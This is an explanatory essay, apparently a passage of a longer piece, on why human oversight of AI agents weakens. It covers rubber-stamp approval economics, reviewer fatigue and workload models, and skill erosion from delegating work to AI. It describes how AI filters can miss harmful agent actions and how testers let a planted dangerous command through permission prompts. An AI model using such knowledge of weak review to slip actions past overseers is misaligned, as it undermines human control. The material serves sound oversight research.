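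The director has to trust that the people below share the organisation's goals and report accurately. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery firm that pays a bonus when drivers scan parcels at the right address. A driver could scan every parcel and then keep it, and the firm's records would look perfect. Telukunta and colleagues recommend sending the most serious alerts straight to an accountable executive. This reduces the number of people who could filter out bad news, but it also uses up the executive's limited attention.

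**AI filters** reduce the number of cases that people see. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 50 of them harmful, and staff can check 200. Checking at random would catch one harmful action a day on average. If a filter flags 100 actions, including 45 of the harmful ones, staff can check all 100 and catch those 45. Five harmful actions a day still get through, and staff won't know this unless they also check some of the actions that the filter passed. If they use their other 100 checks for this, they will find a missed action about once every 20 days, by which time about 100 have got through.

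The organisation therefore has to trust the filter in the cases that nobody looks at. This is riskier if the filter and the agents use the same underlying model, because they may share blind spots. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different models where failures would matter most.

### Measurement or analogy?

Telukunta and colleagues present two formulas for adequate oversight. In the first, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system and H(A) is that of the agents' behaviour:

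H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O).

The right-hand side is the information that oversight and behaviour share, which cannot exceed H(O). The condition therefore holds for any overseer, even one who approves everything, because both sides are then zero.

The second formula can fail. It requires that V_human × G ≥ V_agents, where G is the gain from filters, summaries and similar aids. Telukunta and colleagues call this a falsifiable design condition, but their empirical studies instead classify 62 failures of AI agents, the features of 22 software tools and the safeguards in 35 companies' deployments. Weak human oversight was at least a contributing factor in 69% of the failures. This is some evidence that oversight matters, but it doesn't show that the agents produced more kinds of situation than the overseers had responses for, because inattentive overseers would also count as weak oversight.

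Janssen more cautiously uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-off audit can't be the only check on agents that keep producing new behaviour, and calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". He also plans an experiment to measure how well overseers can tell what happened. Three panels of experts would examine the same cases, each panel with more informative records than the last, to see how many questions about the agents' behaviour each can answer. He has not reported results.

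An exercise in Ashby's book comes closer to measurement. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and set one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep the ship safe, so countering the disturbances it faces normally takes no more than 6.3 bits per second of control. The calculation is possible because the ship has few controls and a long record of safe voyages.

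For AI agents, researchers would have to list the situations that arise in a particular job, group those that need the same response, and record which responses overseers actually give and how quickly. Some of this data would be fairly easy to collect. Telukunta and colleagues recommend timed quarterly drills in which staff practise stopping their agents. The times would show whether staff could step in before an action became irreversible.

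## When does human review become a rubber stamp?

Staff who could stop an AI agent in time may still approve whatever it proposes. **Rubber-stamp review** is human approval that the rules require but that no longer catches errors. It can result from laziness or from a sensible judgment that careful review isn't worthwhile.

### One reviewer's choice

Suppose a reviewer at an insurance firm can either check a claim that an AI has settled or simply approve it. Checking is worth her while only if

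p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the AI made a mistake, d is the chance that a check would catch it, L is the loss she herself would bear if it got through, and c is what the check costs her in time and effort. Say that a check costs her $2 and catches 80% of mistakes, and that each missed mistake costs her $100.

| AI error rate | Expected loss a check saves her | Smallest loss that would make her check |
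|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.00 | $50 |
| 0.5% | $0.40 | $500 |

She checks at an error rate of 5% and stops at 0.5%, although she is no lazier than before.

Her choice may still be bad for other people. If a missed mistake does $1,000 of damage in total, a check at the 0.5% error rate prevents $4 of damage on average and costs only $2. She skips it because she bears only a tenth of the damage. But if the error rate is below 0.25%, the check costs more than it saves even when all the damage counts, so skipping it is the right decision. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight has failed.

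Real reviewers can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who considers the full loss from mistakes, whoever bears it, and decides how many minutes to spend on each AI draft. If a draft contains a mistake, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed mistake causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

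Above that rate, the worker checks just enough that 0.85% of drafts still go out with a mistake, whatever the AI's error rate. The worker spends about 16 minutes checking each draft from an AI with a 20% error rate, and about 9 minutes if the error rate is 5%. Better AI therefore saves time without improving quality until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when the worker stops checking.

Trusting the AI too much is more harmful. A worker who believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is 5% doesn't check at all, so 5% of drafts go out with a mistake. The worker seems to save 9 minutes per draft, but the extra mistakes lose more time than that, for a net loss of about 16 minutes. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer. When he told the reviewer that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong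 figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The test measured only how one AI model responded to stated costs, so it doesn't show how people behave.

Reviewers also have to check many drafts to learn that review is no longer necessary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, they must check 352 drafts and find no mistakes.

### Paying for attention

An employer could pay reviewers for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as AI improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains.

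Suppose the insurance firm pays its reviewer a bonus for every claim that turns out to have been decided correctly. If the AI is right 99.5% of the time, she collects the bonus almost every time without looking, and checking a claim raises her chance of collecting it by only 0.4 percentage points. The bonus has to be at least $500 to make the check worth $2 of effort, and the firm has to pay it on nearly every claim. At an error rate of 5%, a $50 bonus would have been enough. Since the check prevents only $4 of damage, no sensible firm would pay about $500 for it.

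Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate pay rules based on accuracy might slow this growth, but pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks don't help, because the AI gets almost all of the checked work right too.

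Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the firm could instead fine the reviewer $500 for each missed mistake, she would have the same motive to check, and the fines would cost a careful reviewer only 50 cents per claim on average. But employers can rarely fine their staff that much.

Bastani and Cachon find that a firm in this position may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Dell'Acqua's earlier model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also implies that a weaker algorithm can produce better combined results. The important case for competitive delegation is the firm that relies on AI alone. It gives up human review that would still be worth having, because getting people to do it properly would cost too much.

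Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes. If the firm plants one in 5% of claims and pays the reviewer slightly more than $50 for each one she catches, it pays her to check however rarely the AI errs. The bonuses cost the firm a little over $2 per claim. This works only if she can't tell planted mistakes from real ones.

Experimental evidence also suggests that incentives affect how carefully people review AI advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people without a suitable incentive to verify AI advice tend to accept it, even when their own judgment would have been better. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people also spent more mental effort and completed fewer tasks.

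### Busy reviewers

In a busy team, the cost of a check includes the delay to everything waiting behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team as a single queue in which AI drafts compete for human attention. Reviewers glance at each draft, estimate the probability that it contains an error, and examine it only if that probability exceeds

π* = θ/(κK).

Here K is the loss from an escaped error, κ is how quickly review reduces the risk (in Lijo's model, κ is an average time), and θ is the loss from the delay that a unit of review time causes. The first moments of review reduce the expected loss at a rate of κK times the error probability, so review is worth starting only if that rate exceeds θ. This is the earlier checking condition in another form.

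The price of attention rises steeply as a team gets busier. Other things equal, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 1 when the team is 50% busy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A little extra review per task barely lengthens the wait when a team has time to spare, but it causes long delays when the team is near capacity. Because review adds to the load, Bartolucci and Vivo solve for a price of attention consistent with the amount of review it leads to.

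In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, the number of drafts stays the same but more of them are high-risk. High-risk drafts need more review and come back for repair more often, which raises the load from 50% to 62% of capacity. The price of attention triples, and the threshold for review rises from about 0.11 to 0.33. A draft with a 20% chance of an error no longer gets a review. A draft with a 40% chance still does, but the review is about 85% shorter. These figures depend on parameters chosen for the illustration and are not measurements of any workplace.

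The reviewers in this model check less even though more of the drafts are now dangerous. They do so because checking now takes more effort, not because they are careless.

AI doesn't necessarily give a team more time for checking, because errors missed in review have to be repaired later. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which a task takes one hour by hand, while an AI draft takes half an hour to review and has a 15% chance of needing a long repair later. With AI, a task takes 0.85 hours on average, including repairs. But if one task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait before anyone starts on it rises from 33 minutes to 42, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, which would keep a team working by hand busy 76% of the time.

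Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers how long whole institutions can keep up as the hours of review they need grow. If this load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed staff postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Institutions can keep up indefinitely only if their review capacity compounds at least as fast as the load. Naito doesn't expect hiring and training to achieve this, but AI tools that keep improving might.

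Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which don't control how much others submit. A firm, by contrast, can tell its own AI to produce less, though competition may make it reluctant to. He also cites evidence that predates generative AI. When promotion left patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

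### Tired reviewers

A reviewer's attention can also decline over a long series of cases. In Turan (2026), *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an AI agent proposes actions, some of which go to a person while the rest go ahead automatically. After ℓ reviews, the person catches a dangerous action with probability

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

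If a human reviewer sees few of the actions, many dangerous ones go ahead unchecked. If the reviewer sees nearly all of them, harmless cases tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. So as the share sent for review rises, the proportion of dangerous actions that get through first falls and then rises. Turan simulated this with 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

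| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that the shape of the curve follows directly from the assumptions about the reviewer and is not a finding about real people. The formula also leaves out rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect.

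The order of the cases also matters, because in this model a review can reduce attention only to later cases. If the person saw the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end could do no harm, and sending everything would be the safest policy. Reviewing cases in order of risk may be impractical, because an agent often needs an answer before it can continue, so cases arrive in the order the work produces them.

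Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people using an AI agent are trying to do their own work while supervising the agent. Each approval request interrupts that work, so they have a reason to approve the request without checking, even when they aren't tired. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of AI can weaken the critical thinking that oversight needs.

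### When rivals don't check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the problem to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time and experience. As the gap between these costs widens, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which gives firms a reason to use the results unchecked.

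In the insurance example, suppose the firm bears only $400 of the $1,000 of damage from a missed mistake and claimants bear the rest. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check costs $2 and saves the firm $1.60, so the firm has no reason to want the check even if it could motivate its reviewers perfectly. A rival that keeps checking has higher costs and may lose customers who can't see the difference. Catalini and colleagues call the hidden damage a "Trojan Horse" externality.

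Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. As AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people do the routine work that teaches them to recognise mistakes. Experts, meanwhile, turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. AI could check other AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots would then create false confidence.

Catalini and colleagues don't consider this outcome inevitable, and most of the forces they expect to prevent it affect the checking condition. Better tools for observing AI systems and secure records of where information came from make checks cheaper. Simulated practice could train experts in place of junior jobs, making checks more likely to catch mistakes. Liability rules and insurance could make firms bear more of the damage. Customers may pay more for results that a firm has verified and stands behind,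 so careful checking could attract business. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to fund verification as a public good.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor those systems.

The pessimistic part of the argument depends on the premise that verification can't speed up as much as automation. That premise is less convincing for tasks that are easy to test mechanically, which Naito excludes from his argument for that reason. Catalini and colleagues themselves observe that AI spread first in work that people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Their premise is more plausible for long projects whose faults take years to appear.

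### What reviewers actually do

The best field evidence on workload comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests as before.

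| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A fixed supply of attention would produce this pattern, so it supports the workload mechanism. Excessive trust in AI explains the pattern less well, because pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

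The thinner review had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviews replaced them well enough. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The company was also atypical because it had unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects.

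Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence for fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of those actions were probably safe, so even a perfect reviewer might have approved nearly as many. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests they give some decisions much more thought than others.

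A controlled test is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting a feature that replaces human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests poorly.

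The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% fits the fatigue model, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain why relatively fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, since a fresh reviewer in Turan's model misses none. The checking condition explains this better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake.

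Other experiments support the incentive mechanism but suggest that people do not always defer to AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which hundreds of radiologists did no better on average with an AI tool than without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. Human review can therefore fail when people overrule good advice, as well as when they approve bad advice.

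None of this evidence tests the competitive mechanism. The software company's reviewers were under pressure from an internal target, and nobody compared the company with a rival that had kept its old standard of review.

Some people who stop approving individual actions may be supervising in a different way. An Anthropic study, summarised in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, but they also interrupted it more often.

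## Can reliance on AI destroy the skill needed to do without it?

Knowing when to interrupt an AI agent, and what to do afterwards, takes skill that people get mostly from doing the work themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automation can erode such skill in industrial plants and aircraft. Operators who used to control a process by hand now watched a machine do it, and had to take over if the machine failed. Skills fade without use, so experienced operators who have only been monitoring may have lost much of theirs. Yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is usually wrong with the process.

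Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned through manual control, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have the same skills. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practice on simulators, although a simulator can't reproduce unknown faults. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because they give operators the least practice.

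Bainbridge takes the amount of automation as given. People often choose for themselves how much to delegate to AI, and they have more reason to delegate as their own work gets worse relative to the AI's.

### A loop between skill and reliance

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop for someone who does many similar tasks. The person's skill s runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work, and the average loss from errors in their own work is (1 − s)². The AI has a fixed skill a, so its average loss is (1 − a)². The person delegates a share p of the tasks to the AI and does the rest.

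Skill grows through the tasks the person does and decays through the tasks they delegate:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps].

The first term in the square brackets represents learning from practice, which is faster when the person still has a lot to learn. The second represents forgetting, and Δ sets its strength relative to learning. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

Delegation grows while the AI outperforms the person and shrinks while the person outperforms the AI:

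dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²],

where κ is the speed at which people change their habits.

Suppose first that p can't change, perhaps because a school lets its pupils use AI for exactly 30% of their exercises. Skill then settles where learning and forgetting cancel out, at

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp).

If Δ = 2, pupils' skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, whether they start as beginners or experts. If the school then cuts the share to 10%, their skill recovers to about 0.82. Fixed delegation therefore lowers skill, but delegating less can reverse the loss.

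When people adjust how much they delegate, the model has two stable outcomes. The person either delegates nothing and reaches perfect skill, or delegates everything and loses all skill. Someone slightly better than the AI delegates less, practises more and pulls further ahead, while someone slightly worse may do the opposite.

### Where is the tipping boundary?

The two outcomes are separated by a tipping boundary that passes through a **saddle**, an equilibrium that attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others. At the saddle, the person is exactly as good as the AI, so they have no reason to change how much they delegate. Their skill also stays put, which requires

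p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa).

With Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, the saddle is where a person delegates one third of their tasks. A person with skill 0.5 who delegates 30% learns slightly faster than they forget, so they overtake the AI and eventually stop using it. If the same person delegates 40%, they forget faster than they learn and eventually lose the skill entirely.

With an AI of skill 0.8, the saddle is at a delegation of only one ninth. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never moves up as the AI improves, so better AI enlarges the region that leads to low skill. Someone with skill 0.5 who delegates 20% of their work ends up with perfect skill if they use the weaker AI, but with none if they use the better one. The theorem also implies that anyone who delegates at all would lose their skill if the AI were good enough.

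Beginners are more vulnerable than experts. With the weaker AI and κ = 3, the paper's default, the boundary is about 24% delegation for someone with skill 0.4 and about 7% for someone with skill 0.2. This supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations, since a newcomer can lose the chance to learn by delegating an amount that would barely affect an expert.

All these percentages depend on Δ. If Δ were 0.5 instead of 2, the saddle for the better AI would move from one ninth to one third. Nobody has measured Δ for this model. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate it, but their example uses invented data.

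The model's all-or-nothing outcomes are also a simplification. Nobody in it permanently does half the work, because any gap between the person and the AI keeps changing how much the person delegates. Many real jobs combine tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly, so a person could delegate the first kind indefinitely and keep practising the second.

### What does the lost skill cost?

A person who starts out worse than the AI benefits from it at first. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage ends after a finite time, and that from then on the person performs worse than if they had never had access to AI. The advantage ends by the time they would have overtaken the AI through practice alone. For someone starting at a skill of 0.4, overtaking an AI of skill 0.8 takes about seven times as long as overtaking one of skill 0.5. A short trial of a good AI could therefore show only benefits,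 even if the long-term effect were harmful.

The eventual loss in performance is less alarming. In the low-skill outcome, the AI does all the work, so the results are exactly as good as the AI's. For an AI of skill a, the average loss is (1 − a)², compared with zero for someone who practised without AI for long enough. That is 0.25 for an AI of skill 0.5, 0.04 at 0.8 and 0.01 at 0.9. As AI improves, more people lose their skill, but losing it reduces their performance less.

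Even this comparison favours people, because under the model's assumptions they eventually become perfect with practice and the AI never does. The theorem about long-term losses doesn't apply to tasks like chess, where programs beat every human player and someone who let a program choose all their moves would never fall behind someone who practised.

The remaining harm is the loss of independence, which the model leaves out. If an AI of skill 0.8 is unavailable for 5% of tasks and the person has lost all their skill, the average loss rises from 0.04 to 0.088, and outages account for more than half of that total. With an AI of skill 0.9, they account for over 80%. The person might also need skill to judge the AI's work, argue with its provider or switch to another, and a model that measures only the quality of finished tasks does not count these uses.

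### Do other assumptions remove the trap?

Huang and Vishnoi vary several parts of the model, mostly using simulations, and find two outcomes each time:

- **Uneven AI.** If the AI is better at some tasks than others, its average loss can stand in for its skill, and the equations stay the same.
- **Misjudged AI.** People who overestimate the AI delegate more, which enlarges the low-skill region. Underestimating it has the opposite effect.
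- **Noise.** When people judge performance imperfectly, those near the boundary can go either way, but most others end up where they would have without noise.
- **Several skills.** With two skills that decay at different rates, there is still a boundary, although it becomes a surface.
- **Learning from the AI.** If people learn by studying the AI's answers, the low-skill outcome rises from zero to βa/(β + Δ), where β is the strength of this learning. If β equals Δ, people keep half the AI's skill.
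- **Improving AI.** As the AI gets better, the boundary can move past someone who had been safely on the high-skill side.

All these versions keep the assumption that delegation responds to performance and weakens skill, so they can't show that this is how people behave.

One way out is for people to retain enough skill while using AI. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), preserving practice during AI-assisted work weakens the loop, and high enough retention removes the second outcome. Huang and Vishnoi's equations allow this too, if people who delegate everything still keep more skill than the AI has. People would then notice that they do better work themselves and delegate less. Keeping more skill than the AI gets harder as AI improves.

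*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) combines skill loss with imitation of more successful peers. In the model, two populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can end up in opposite states, depending on how expertise is divided between users and non-users. A temporary increase in AI's benefit, such as from a period of low prices, can leave a population reliant on AI even after the benefit returns to its old level.

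### Protecting practice

Huang and Vishnoi examine three interventions. In the first, people respond more strongly to evidence that the AI is doing worse than they are. This enlarges the high-skill region, but only for people who are already better than the AI, so it would not help beginners.

The second adds a cost λ to each use of AI, which could represent self-discipline, a reward for practice or a deliberate inconvenience. Delegation then grows only if

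(1 − s)² > (1 − a)² + λ.

With λ = 0.21, people treat an AI of skill 0.8 as if its skill were 0.5, and the saddle moves from one ninth back to one third. This helps beginners as well as experts.

The third is a penalty when a teacher or employer detects that submitted work was done by AI. In the paper, detection raises the loss on AI work from (1 − a)² to 1 − a. This increase shrinks towards zero as the AI approaches perfection, so a penalty of this form would be weakest against the best AI.

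Competition could have the opposite effect to the second intervention. Suppose a firm saves σ on each delegated task, measured on the same scale as the loss from errors. Delegation then grows whenever (1 − s)² + σ > (1 − a)². For an AI of skill 0.8, delegation grows even when the worker is perfect if the saving exceeds 0.04. The high-skill outcome is then no longer stable, and everyone who delegates at all eventually loses their skill. Huang and Vishnoi don't analyse this case, but it is the closest to competitive delegation, because a firm under pressure to cut costs may stop using people who still do better work than the AI.

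### Would a firm pay to keep its workers skilled?

A firm could look further ahead than the people in that model and keep workers in practice for when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines when this would be profitable. In each of the model's two periods, the AI fails with probability π, and the worker then does the job alone. The firm chooses the worker's engagement h, the share of the AI-assisted work that still goes through the worker. If the worker is less productive than the AI, engagement reduces output today but can preserve skill for later.

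If a is the AI's output when it works, a worker of skill s starts the next period with skill

s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](a − s),

where φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate of erosion. Learning depends on the failure rate because workers need occasional failures in order to practise working alone. The worker's skill holds steady when the square brackets equal zero, which requires

h = γ/(φπ + γ).

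With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, values from one of the paper's illustrations, the firm must engage the worker in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time. The required share rises to 86% if the AI fails 10% of the time, and to 98% if it fails 1% of the time. More reliable AI therefore reduces both the need for skilled workers and the practice that keeps them skilled, as Bainbridge observed.

It also gives the firm less reason to invest in workers' skill. In the same illustration, a firm whose workers can't leave invests in their skill only if it expects the AI to fail more than about 10% of the time in the second period. Above that rate, it engages the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to gain and cost less in wages. The quality of the AI's output in the second period doesn't affect this decision, because the worker's skill matters then only when the AI fails.

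For many businesses this would be a sensible policy. But in this model, the firm's only loss from a failure is the output that a less productive worker can't replace. In a power station or hospital, a rare failure could harm other people far more than the firm, so the firm would invest too little even if it calculated perfectly.

### When workers can leave

Workers take their skills with them when they change jobs. In the version with two firms, workers choose between the firms again at the start of the second period. On average each firm then gets half of the later profit from a worker's skill, whichever firm paid to build it. Singh and colleagues prove that if workers respond only weakly to the prospect of gaining skill, each firm invests no more than a firm whose workers can't leave, and usually less.

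But some workers care about their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. If workers respond strongly enough to how a job will affect their skills, a firm may keep them engaged in the work to attract them, even in the final period, when it has no later use for their skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, firms have more reason to do this for workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, because engaging them reduces output less and any skill they gain is worth more in the labour market. Competition for workers could therefore preserve the skills of experienced staff without helping beginners build theirs.

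Two identical firms can also end up behaving differently. In one example, one firm engages its workers fully and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other doesn't engage its workers at all and earns 7.732 because it benefits from skills its rival paid for. If neither firm built skill, either would gain by starting, so some investment continues, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. But the AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the result is weak evidence about firms with reliable AI.

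Even a firm that looks ahead may lose skill. Singh and colleagues cite a related model by Caosun and Aral in which a forward-looking decision-maker can rationally adopt AI even though it erodes skill in the long run.

### When the AI changes too

In the models so far, the AI's quality doesn't depend on human skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) links the two. It tracks people's fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge), each of which supports the other. Without AI, fluid intelligence settles at about 88 and crystallized intelligence at about 105 on an IQ-like scale.

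The AI's capability quickly rises to a ceiling

Z = K + κ₁X + κ₂Y,

where X is fluid intelligence, Y is crystallized intelligence, and K is the part of AI capability that doesn't depend on people. AI then changes how strongly each human ability sustains itself and supports the other. The effect grows with Z relative to human ability, slowly at first and then steeply. At the paper's benchmark for a leading AI model, it is about 8% of its maximum.

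AI can either weaken or strengthen people's reasoning and knowledge. Suppose it reduces their ability to maintain fluid reasoning by a fraction n but increases the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by a fraction p (not the delegation share p used earlier). If p is less than n, both reasoning and knowledge decline. If p is between n and 1.89n, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. If p is above 1.89n, both rise, because people's greater knowledge also helps them reason. With n = 0.5 and p = 0.7, for example, reasoning falls by about 2 points and knowledge rises by about 3.

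Human abilities can collapse in the model if AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. If the maximum reduction is 1.5 times the original contribution, the stable human state disappears when K reaches about 12. Just below that value, the model also has a saddle, so a large enough shock could tip people into decline. As human abilities fall, the AI's ceiling falls too, but the AI's capability relative to people rises, which strengthens the harmful effect. If the maximum reduction is below about 1.23 times the original contribution, and AI changes nothing else, no such collapse occurs within the range of AI capability that Jolakoski and colleagues examine.

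Other settings produce a cycle in which human abilities rise and fall every 31.5 years. In this cycle, fluid intelligence varies between about 9 and 43 on a scale where 100 is average, which is implausible as a forecast for a whole population. Jolakoski and colleagues present the cycle only as a possibility within the model. They chose values for the AI's effects rather than estimating them, because they know of no data on how people's abilities change over many years of AI use.

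### Where the three models agree and differ

| | Huang and Vishnoi | Singh and colleagues | Jolakoski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses how much to use AI?** | The user, by comparing current performance | The firm, by comparing profits over two periods | Nobody, since AI's effect depends on its capability |
| **Long-run outcome** | Perfect skill or none | Not modelled | Decline, improvement, a mixture, collapse or cycles |
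| **Effect of better AI** | More people lose their skill | A firm whose workers can't leave invests less if AI is more reliable | AI's existing effects get stronger, whether good or bad |

In all three models, AI can reduce skill while the work still looks good. They differ on whether this is the usual result of better AI. Huang and Vishnoi's pessimistic conclusion depends on people judging AI only by how well it does today's task. The firm in Singh and colleagues' model looks one period ahead and may protect its workers' skills if it expects the AI to keep failing. Jolakoski and colleagues allow AI to strengthen human abilities directly, so their model can't predict decline until someone measures whether AI weakens those abilities more than it strengthens them.

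None of the three models includes human influence. But if people need to be able to work without AI in order to refuse its decisions or replace the system, losing that ability would weaken their influence.

### Could people relearn?

In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, anyone with a little skill left can recover by practising without AI. Someone whose skill has fallen to 0.01 would need about twice as long to catch up with an AI of skill 0.8 as someone starting at 0.4. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, people can also always recover through independent practice, though the paper notes that relearning may get harder in some fields after long disuse.

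Skills are hard to regain in both models because people have little reason to practise while the AI does the job better. A firm that retrained its staff would have to accept worse work, or pay for the same work twice, until the staff caught up. Relearning could be harder still if everyone in a profession had lost the skill. The learners in Huang and Vishnoi's model improve because an evaluator, such as a teacher, tells them how well they did, and that evaluator might then have to be an AI.

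## How well does a model of skill loss fit the data?

The models of skill loss described so far use rates of learning and forgetting that their designers picked for illustration. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to estimate such rates from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots. They conclude that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of human level, and that leading AI models reached that threshold in 2023.

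### The model and its headline results

Let H be human capability, D the share of tasks people delegate and K the AI's capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

The equations work much like Huang and Vishnoi's, with α as the rate of learning and β as the rate of forgetting. They add a small number ε, set at 0.01, which lets people slowly relearn a skill they have lost completely, and a term δD, which makes people delegate more when others do.

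Park and colleagues turned these equations into an agent-based model of 100 people and ran it for 200 steps. The AI was unavailable in 5% of steps.

| AI capability | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the model, two remedies reduce skill loss when the AI has a capability of 0.9. Human capability ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails, but at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, if the AI is unavailable in a quarter of steps. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises human capability from 0.159 to 0.305, an increase of 92%.

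Both remedies look more effective as ratios than as absolute levels of capability. The simulated people start at about 0.8, so with 20% mandatory practice they still lose more than 60% of their capability. They must do 40% of tasks themselves to end above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the threshold for resilience. Outages also lower the quality of work, which the 2.7 figure doesn't include. When people delegate everything they can, average quality is 0.9 with an AI that never fails and about 0.76 with one that fails a quarter of the time.

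### Where does the 85% come from?

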